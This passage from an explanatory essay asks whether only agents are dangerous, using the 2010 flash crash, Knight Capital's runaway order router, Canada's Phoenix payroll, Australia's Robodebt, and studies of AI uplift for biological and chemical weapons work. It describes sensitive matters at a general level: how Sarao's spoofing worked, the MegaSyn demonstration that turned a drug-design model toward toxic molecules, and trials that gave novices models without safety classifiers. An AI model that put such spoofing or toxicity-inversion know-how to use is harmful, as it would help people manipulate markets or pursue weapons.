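The algorithm had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 afterwards, and the market still recovered. The same rule was running during both the fall and the recovery, so it can't explain the crash without an account of why buyers withdrew.

### Rival explanations

The CME objected to the official report and defended the order as legitimate and consistent with market practice, in a reply reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). It noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the order was running. The CME had an interest in defending its market and its customers. The second figure is also a weak defence of the algorithm, because the algorithm was designed to stay near 9 per cent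 of the volume, and the complaint is that circulating contracts had inflated that volume.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined the role of high-frequency traders in the crash, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the account on each side. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day but kept their holdings small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. They measured, second by second, how these accounts' holdings moved with the price on the three ordinary days before the crash, and tested whether the relationship changed during it. While prices were falling, the relationship didn't change significantly for the high-frequency traders, but it did for the slower middlemen.

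Carrying on as usual does not fully clear high-frequency traders of blame, because they normally trade in the direction in which the price is about to move, which does not necessarily steady the market. Just before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as prices dropped further. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so a 75,000-contract order was far more than they would have absorbed. The study is not fully independent of the official report, which drew on an early version of it, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC.

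Another explanation is that the links between markets broke down. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Bart Zhou Yueshen describes research with Albert Menkveld which found that prices for the same shares on different exchanges diverged before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to fall. If arbitrage had stopped working, sellers in one market could no longer reach buyers in another. On this account, the mutual fund company was itself a victim, and Yueshen and Menkveld estimate that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling at bad prices.

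Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of some trades were reaching the market later and later as prices fell, so traders may have been looking at stale prices. The recovery began soon after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system started labelling these trades as late. The delays could have frightened buyers away, or they could have simply resulted from very heavy trading. Aldrich and colleagues called this finding preliminary.

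Five years after the crash, US authorities said that Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, had contributed to it. He used a program for *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, starting at least three or four steps above the best price on offer. It moved the orders whenever the market moved, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling, and Sarao could buy from them at lower prices.

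On the day of the crash, Sarao's program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. Its orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of the sell side of the order book. Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance in the market, and pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, the scheme ran for years and made at least $12.8 million. He was sentenced to a year of home detention after what prosecutors called extraordinary cooperation (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

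Sarao was guilty of spoofing, but that doesn't establish that his spoofing caused the crash. According to the CFTC's own timeline, he cancelled the program's orders at 2:40 Eastern time, a minute or two before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues found that order imbalances so far from the current price had little or no relation to later price changes, and considered it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders had caused the crash. They couldn't rule out that other programs were reading those orders and left the market because of them. Sarao also went on spoofing for years without another crash on that scale, which suggests that spoofing was at most one of several causes.

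Aldrich and colleagues thought the evidence fitted the official explanation, a large order arriving in a market already under strain. Fortune (2016) reports that this explanation had been widely criticised. No one can rerun the day, and outsiders have never seen the code of most of the trading programs involved. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said when the report came out that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*), and later research has mostly supported that view.

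### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The loss at Knight Capital has a much simpler explanation. Knight was a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received customers' orders, called parent orders, and filled them by sending smaller child orders to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

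The router had a function called Power Peg, which sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the parent order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had formerly switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work.

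When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the router should have sent perhaps ten orders for 100 shares each and then stopped. The eighth server kept sending them. From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per customer order.

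The fault lasted about 45 minutes. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them. Some other investors got worse prices than they should have, and some got better ones.

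Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Starting at about 8 a.m., 90 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it did not show the limits or stop any orders.

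The attempted repair made things worse. Technicians suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had the old code, so the flag now switched on Power Peg there too.

### Scoring the trading programs

The algorithm that sold the E-minis arguably meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It read the market's trading volume, sold contracts, and kept running for many minutes with a built-in target. Its sales, and the trading they set off, changed the volume it read next. High-frequency trading programs meet the definition for similar reasons, but their code is secret, so we have to judge them by how their accounts traded.

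Power Peg's child orders originally changed a counter that it checked before sending more, so it passed the test that an agent's actions affect what it later senses. Moving the counter broke that loop. The version that lost $460 million is therefore less clearly an agent than the version Knight used before 2003, much as MCAS was less clearly an agent when its sensor was broken. The table also lists the later version's reactivity as disputed, because it responded to new customer orders but not to the trades that filled them.

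| Item | E-mini selling algorithm | High-frequency trading programs | Power Peg on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acts on it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Over time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Own agenda | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Affects later sensing | Pass | Pass | Disputed |
| Autonomy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Social ability | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
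| Reactivity | Pass | Pass | Disputed |
| Pro-activeness | Disputed | Pass | Disputed |

Under Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, the main doubts about trading systems are whether they communicate and whether they take initiative. An order is a message in a fixed format, and on the E-mini market everyone can see the prices and quantities of waiting orders near the current price. Whether that amounts to a communication language is debatable, but spoofing strengthens the case that orders can communicate. Sarao's program placed orders that were never supposed to trade, so they were useful only for influencing what other traders and their programs concluded from them.

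The selling algorithm applied one formula every minute, much like a thermostat, so a strict reader could say it lacked initiative. However, Jennings and Wooldridge credited even an alert about share prices with initiative, and the selling algorithm did much more than send alerts. The case for initiative is stronger for high-frequency traders, which looked for profitable trades that no customer had requested.

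Automated trading is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the claim that only agents are dangerous. The programs in the 2010 crash were agents under Franklin and Graesser's definition, so they support a link between agency and danger. They count as dangerous non-agents only if placing an order isn't communication or, in the selling algorithm's case, if following a fixed rule isn't initiative. Power Peg is a slightly better counterexample, but only because its counter was missing.

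### Harm that no single program contains

The fault at Knight was in one program. Testing Power Peg alone with an imaginary customer order would have shown that it didn't stop. The SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the episode.

The E-mini algorithm would have passed such a test, because it sold about 9 per cent of the volume, as its users wanted. According to the official account, it was dangerous because it ran alongside programs that inflated the volume, in a market with too few lasting buyers. Simulations suggest that changing any one of several parts of such a system can make a crash less likely or less severe. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) cites simulations in which either a smaller order or fewer high-frequency traders greatly reduced the fall. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*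 (2018), leaving more time between the seller's orders made a crash less likely.

The traders in such a model don't need a harmful strategy. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) simulates a market in which each high-frequency trader in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to buy or sell. If n of them are active, the probability that exactly k sell is

n! / (k!(n − k)!) × (½)ⁿ.

In the model, each high-frequency trader is equally likely to buy or sell, at random. With ten active traders, the chance that eight or more are selling at once is about 5 per cent. With a hundred, the chance that eighty or more are selling is below one in a billion. Flash crashes occur in the model when these traders' orders happen to bunch on the sell side while the gap between buying and selling prices is wide. The simulation shows only that a crash can arise this way, since real high-frequency traders don't choose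 at random.

The interacting programs, treated as one system, did the damage. That system has no agenda of its own, so it fails one of Franklin and Graesser's tests, which might save the counterexample. But it consists largely of agents, so someone who believes that only agents are dangerous could reply that their claim covers such systems.

The two kinds of failure also need different safeguards. In November 2010, six months after the crash, the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the orders their systems send to the market, including duplicates and orders beyond a preset financial limit. Such controls could have stopped Power Peg within moments. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and Knight had concluded that it complied. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

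A broker's controls are less useful when every program is working as intended, because no broker sees the whole market. The exchange does, and its five-second pause in 2010 may have helped end the crash, though Aldrich and colleagues weren't sure it did. Since 2013, US exchanges have also blocked trades in a share at prices too far from its recent average. The Dodd–Frank financial reforms made spoofing explicitly illegal in the United States. Sudden crashes and rebounds have continued, including in US government bonds in October 2014 and the British pound in October 2016, and Yueshen counts several more in 2019.

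## Payroll and benefits programs

Franklin and Graesser used payroll software as an example of an ordinary program to contrast with agents. They allowed that such a program might in some sense perceive the world through its input and act on it through its output, but they gave two reasons why it is not an agent, either of which is enough to exclude it. Its output does not normally affect what it senses later, since this month's payslips don't change how many hours people work next month. It also runs once and then "goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again.

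Franklin and Graesser recognized that the line between agents and ordinary programs is not always clear. In discussing an IBM definition that requires only some degree of independence, they asked how to classify a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of the month. Such a timer would make the program a little more like an agent without changing anyone's pay.

Neither reason concerns how much depends on the program's output. Two governments have done serious damage with programs of this kind, Canada's with one that calculated its employees' pay and Australia's with one that calculated welfare debts.

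### How Phoenix got people's pay wrong

Canada's federal government used to run its payroll on a 40-year-old system with about 2,000 pay advisors, specialists who entered changes and corrected errors. In 2009 it began work on a replacement called Phoenix, a commercial program that IBM helped customise. It also moved much of the work to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, where 460 advisors were supposed to do the work previously done by 1,200. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the government expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year.

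For an employee whose pay the centre handles, a change goes through five steps:

1. The employee's department enters the change, such as a promotion, in its own personnel system.
2. A pay advisor enters further details into Phoenix.
3. Phoenix calculates the pay.
4. The department checks the amount and authorises it.
5. The government pays the employee.

The third step was difficult because Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 pay rules and exchange data with 34 personnel systems. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, added over 200 custom programs to handle this.

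Many errors began earlier, because Phoenix worked properly only if staff entered changes as they happened. Departments were used to sending the paperwork afterwards. For new employees, they submitted it an average of 8 to 10 days after the person started work. Employees who stand in for a superior are entitled to extra "acting pay", which departments often processed retroactively. Phoenix could not handle those retroactive requests automatically when it launched, and these requests made up about a quarter of the queue in 2017.

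After the launch, the department also discovered that entering certain data while Phoenix was calculating pay caused errors, so it locked advisors out of parts of the system for about five of every ten working days. Departments had trouble getting in to check paycheques before they went out, and any mistake they missed became another request in the queue.

| | Early 2016 | Mid-2017 |
|---|---|---|
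| Outstanding requests at the pay centre | 95,600 | 494,500 |
| Employees with an outstanding request | 35,900 | Over 150,000 |
| Employees with an error in their latest paycheque | 30% (April 2016) | 51% (April 2017) |

The last row comes from a sample of employees, 62 per cent of whom received the wrong pay at least once in the 2016–17 financial year. In June 2017 the government owed 51,000 underpaid employees $228 million, while 59,000 overpaid employees owed it $295 million.

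### The bill, and the position in 2026

In 2017 the government expected to spend $540 million on fixing the problems, and the Auditor General warned that this would not be enough (CFRA (2017)). In June 2025 a senior official put the cost at $5.1 billion (Duggan (2025), *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*). That is more than 70 times the annual savings that Phoenix was supposed to bring.

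Phoenix is still running. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. About two thirds of the errors in the audited transactions came from data entry, and the rest from delays. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) gives a much more cheerful figure, an average accuracy of 98.4 per cent for each two-weekly payroll. The two are less far apart than they look. If 1.6 per cent of employees were paid wrongly each time, and the errors fell at random, the share with at least one error in 26 paydays would be

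1 − 0.984²⁶ ≈ 0.34,

or about a third. The government and the auditors may not count errors in the same way, but a small error rate per payday is quite compatible with a large number of people being paid wrongly during the year.

In September 2025 the backlog stood at over 233,000 transactions affecting more than 133,000 people, and two thirds of the transactions were over a year old. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), the pay centre's whole queue was 65 per cent below its January 2018 peak by 25 March 2026. The government plans to move the first three departments to a new system, Dayforce, in 2027 and the last by March 2031, at a preliminary cost of more than $4.2 billion. Because it has been slow to simplify the pay rules, it is also customising Dayforce.

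### Robodebt's arithmetic

Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared those reports with tax office data to find people it had overpaid, as Information Age describes. The department divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Write Y for the year's income, R for the benefit a person received in a given fortnight, and B(x) for the benefit due to somebody who earned x in that fortnight. The supposed overpayment for the fortnight was then

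R − B(Y/26).

Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (these rates are invented). A cleaner has no work from July to December, truthfully reports no income, and receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. In January she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June she has earned $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over the year.

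| July to December | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$5,850** |

If she doesn't answer the department's letters, a 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to $6,435, almost everything she received while she was out of work. Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it would really owe $5,850 for those six months, but would have the same yearly income, so the department can't tell the two people apart from the yearly total.

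Deanna Amato's case ended the practice. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says that the government claimed $2,754 from her, wrote to her at an old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and then seized her tax refund. She did not know about the debt. In November 2019 the government conceded the case, and the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The Canberra Times quotes Justice Davies's statement that no evidence supported the assumption of equal fortnightly earnings. The newspaper also points out that the government had contrary evidence in the income Amato had reported at the time.

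Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

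### Scoring the two programs

The table scores a single run of each program.

| Item | Phoenix pay run | Robodebt calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Pass | Pass |
| Acts on it | Disputed | Disputed |
| Over time | Fail | Fail |
| Own agenda | Disputed | Disputed |
| Affects later sensing | Fail | Fail |
| Autonomy | Disputed | Disputed |
| Social ability | Disputed | Disputed |
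| Reactivity | Fail | Fail |
| Pro-activeness | Fail | Fail |

Both programs fail Franklin and Graesser's definition for the two reasons they gave. The first reason also excludes language models that answer once and stop. Both programs also fail the weak notion of agency, because neither monitors its environment for changes or initiates actions. It is disputed whether Phoenix's links to the personnel systems and the letters that reported Robodebt's results count as social ability. Franklin and Graesser also wondered about a payroll program with "a decidedly primitive communication language".

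Social media recommenders passed both of Franklin and Graesser's tests once we counted the whole service, and perhaps Phoenix should too, but its whole service includes the staff who process pay, so we would be describing a government office. Phoenix has been in service for ten years, and with those staff included it does have a loop that keeps running, since employees complained about wrong paycheques and their complaints became new input. But a complaint usually had to wait for an advisor, whereas a recommender logs its users' reactions automatically. Even in the four weeks to 19 November 2025, staff processed 92,000 of the pay centre's 114,000 completed transactions by hand (Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Public Service Pay Centre dashboard* (2025)).

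Robodebt's loop is weaker still, because the program worked on income people had earned in past years, which no debt notice could change. A reply with better evidence might change the calculation, but only if the person received the notice and still had the evidence.

These systems are therefore stronger counterexamples than MCAS or the trading programs to the claim that only agents are dangerous. MCAS and the trading programs met at least one definition of an agent, or arguably did.

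### Blaming the officials

It is natural to object that officials and managers did this harm, and that the programs only did arithmetic.

In 2012 IBM estimated that Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, would cost $274 million to build and introduce, but the approved budget was $155 million. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the executives in charge removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, and left others untested rather than ask for more money. They also cancelled the only pilot, partly because of major defects and partly to avoid delaying the launch. Auditors checked 111 of the functions that Phoenix needed at launch and found that 30 were missing. About a fifth of the other 81 had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. The Auditor General called all this an "incomprehensible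 failure" of management and oversight.

The managers failed largely by launching a defective program, Phoenix. Its missing functions and its errors in calculating pay were faults in the program, whoever was responsible for them. The department at first blamed staff elsewhere for entering data wrongly, but by January 2017 it accepted that the causes were more complicated.

Robodebt is a better case for the objection, because the program did what its designers intended. Averaging was policy, and according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the department developed the proposal and the Minister for Social Services put it forward in 2015. Terry Dwyer, a former adviser in the Prime Minister's department, commented under an article from The Conversation that averaging had looked like a programmer's mistake, since anyone who read the legislation for a few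 minutes would see that entitlement is fortnightly.

Schneider (2023), in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, says the report describes a scheme known from the start to conflict with social security law. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the Commission found dishonesty and collusion to keep this from coming to light. It also found that the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the appeals tribunal had done nothing effective to hinder the scheme. A sealed chapter recommended referring several people for civil or criminal proceedings. Commissioner Catherine Holmes also criticised the method, calling income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

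The same objection about human fault would apply to agents. Boeing chose to let MCAS rely on one sensor, and Morris chose the one-in-seven rule that made his worm multiply. Prosecutors charged Morris, but nobody concluded that the worm was harmless. If human fault meant that a program wasn't dangerous, hardly any of the agents that have done harm would count as dangerous.

The two programs still differ in degree, because the worm found its own targets, including computers Morris had never heard of, while Australian officials chose both the rule and the people it would apply to. This makes the officials more clearly to blame than Morris was for any particular computer, but it doesn't make their program less dangerous to a person with irregular earnings.

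### Why the errors did so much damage

A wrong price from ShopBot did no harm until a shopper relied on it, but errors by Phoenix and Robodebt took effect whether or not the person agreed, because both programs had official authority. Phoenix underpaid some employees, and people with a false debt from Robodebt could face a penalty, a debt collector or the loss of a tax refund.

Automation also let the Australian department plan to apply its process to 866,857 possible overpayments from just three financial years. At an hour each and 1,700 working hours a year, checking them by hand would have taken one official about 510 years. An official doing so might also have noticed that a recipient had truthfully reported no income, though the officials who ignored warnings about the law might have ignored that too.

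The people affected by a mistake had to seek the correction themselves. Employees with a pay problem had to file a request and wait more than three months on average, and by mid-2017 about 49,000 had waited over a year. Robodebt went further by treating a person's silence as confirmation of the debt. The scheme began in 2015 and reached back to the financial year 2010–11, so people could need proof of their earnings in particular fortnights about five years earlier. The court in Amato's case put the burden back on the government, which needed grounds for believing that she owed the money.

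Neither program was fast or hard to switch off. Australian officials had more than four years to work out what was wrong, while the pilots of the 737 MAX had minutes. But the people who could stop the Australian program were not the ones being told to pay the debts. Services Australia says in *Information about income apportionment* that it no longer uses income averaging.

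## One-shot models that give hazardous assistance

Unlike Phoenix and Robodebt, a one-shot model usually has no official authority behind it. It turns one input into one output and then stops, with no tools and no memory of its own. The output may be an essay or a list of molecules, and it has no effect until somebody reads it. Governments and AI companies still worry about such models because some outputs could help a person make a chemical or biological weapon.

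### A function that stops

Mathematically, a one-shot model is a function, y = f(x), with perhaps some randomness in the output. For a language model, x is a prompt and y is a reply made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one of them. The probability of a whole reply of n tokens is therefore

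P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

One of the possible tokens marks the end of the reply, and the calculation stops when the software draws it. Whether the reader follows the advice, and whether it works, does not affect the model.

Chatbots seem to remember what a user typed earlier, but the model inside usually doesn't. The chat program keeps a transcript and sends all of it back each time. If the user types m₁, gets the reply y₁ and then types m₂, the second reply is

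y₂ = f(m₁, y₁, m₂).

A long conversation is a series of single calls, each with a longer input than the last.

The table scores one reply from a language model and one run of a program that designs drug molecules.

| Item | Language model, one reply | Drug-design model, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Senses its environment | Pass | Pass |
| Acts on it | Disputed | Disputed |
| Over time | Fail | Fail |
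| Own agenda | Disputed | Pass |
| Affects later sensing | Fail | Fail |
| Autonomy | Disputed | Disputed |
| Social ability | Pass | Fail |
| Reactivity | Disputed | Fail |
| Pro-activeness | Fail | Fail |

Both models fail Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same reasons a pay run does, and they fail the weak notion because they never take the initiative. They count as sensing their surroundings only on a generous reading that includes a prompt or a data file in those surroundings. The language model does have social ability, because people can question it in ordinary English. Whether it has its own agenda is disputed. Training adjusts it to write replies that people rate highly, which resembles a built-in goal, but the prompt determines what any particular reply is for.

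### From an answer to a hazard

Before a model's answer can hurt anyone, a person has to understand it, get materials, do the work and then use the result. As a rough simplification, let p be the chance that someone arrives at a correct plan, and q the chance that they can carry out a correct plan. Their chance of success is p × q, so even a perfect answer is harmless if q is zero. If p is 5 per cent and q is 2 per cent, both invented figures, the chance of success is 0.1 per cent. A model that raises p to 20 per cent raises the chance of success to 0.4 per cent.

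Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. The comparison matters because a model that only repeats what anyone could find with a search engine adds little danger.

If a vaccine researcher and a poisoner type the same words into the same one-shot model, their replies come from the same probability distribution, because the model receives only the words and not the purpose behind them. Professional credentials don't establish that a request is safe. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, scientists used its Claude chatbot for biology research that could have had dangerous uses.

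### A drug-design model turned towards toxicity

The best-known demonstration came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company in 2020 to speak about how someone might misuse its software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try misusing it themselves.

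Their program, MegaSyn, generated candidate molecules and scored them on how likely they were to have a desired effect. Predicted toxicity normally lowered a candidate's score, but for the demonstration the researchers made it raise the score. The program listed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules, many of which the software predicted to be more toxic than an existing nerve agent. Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues published the result in 2022.

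The molecules were only predictions, and the company made none of them. Ekins and Urbina were so uneasy about the list that they didn't narrow it down by computer, so nobody knows how many of the 40,000 would be as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software without evidence that it could readily lead to a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University argued, in effect, that such a quick source of candidates could still speed up the work.

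MegaSyn helped with one part of p, finding a candidate, and did nothing for q. Its contribution to the hazard is real but limited, since people who want to poison others already have known poisons to choose from. The result is nevertheless famous. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in the magazine's Japanese edition, puts the 40,000 molecules in its headline, while noting that quite a few scientists consider present controls sufficient.

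The demonstration is more informative about the agent criteria. Urbina remarked that the run "wasn't any different from something we had done before". A program that looks for medicines and one that looks for poisons score the same on all nine items, because the criteria cover whether a system has an agenda but don't distinguish between agendas.

### Novices in a laboratory

Language models raise a wider worry than MegaSyn did because they can answer questions about every stage of a project, including why an experiment failed. By early 2025 they were doing very well on written tests. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether such a model would let a novice do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

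Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether LLMs improve novices' performance in biology. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous topics.

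The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models. Staff then gave them goals but no instructions for reaching them, and the list of available materials included many they didn't need. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

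| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main outcome, the group with models did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). If the models had no effect, a result at least this favourable to them would occur by chance about three times in four.

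The group with models showed signs of faster partial progress. They succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than the group without. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks after the preliminary one into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

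The trial can't show that models made no difference, because almost everyone failed. Its designers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

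In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the study with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Novices at a computer

The other large study of February 2026 came from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using the internet alone and using the internet with models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each,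 under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

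- At 5 per cent accuracy, the odds are 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053.
- Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219.
- Odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219/1.219 ≈ 18 per cent.

Novices with models were right about three and a half times as often as novices without them, but they were still wrong more than four times out of five.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5 per cent with the internet and 28 per cent with models. Experts without AI scored 22 per cent, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may favour the novices. Models helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper the task was based on, and the group without models scored slightly higher (58 per cent against 53). This suggests that part of a model's value lies in finding the right source, although an accidental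 omission from the participants' instructions makes the result harder to interpret.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Models alone scored 49 per cent on a molecular biology test and 61 per cent on a set of questions about laboratory research, while novices using them scored 25 and 42 per cent. The novices apparently failed to ask for the best answers or rejected them when they got them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, however, assisted novices scored 28 per cent and the best model alone scored 21 per cent.

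The UK government's AI Security Institute found a similar benefit for written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute checked some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described the increase in odds as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the benefit. If, hypothetically, 20 per cent of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 per cent of the group using models succeeded, or 2.7 times the success rate.

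### Why the results differ

The computer-based study measured something close to p, the chance of having the right answer. The laboratory trial measured p × q, because participants also had to turn their answers into working samples. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

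One explanation is that q was low and models could do little to raise it. Laboratory work relies on *tacit knowledge*, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. A video may teach this better than text, which would explain the votes for YouTube. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also treats lack of skill, more than lack of knowledge, as the main obstacle for novices.

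In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, challenged this explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They re-examined the Active Site participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

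The reanalysis changes the estimates of p and q a good deal:

| | p (right choice) | q (success after a right choice) | p × q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 56/60 = 93% | 12/56 = 21% | 20% |
| Reanalysis | 29/60 = 48% | 12/29 = 41% | 20% |

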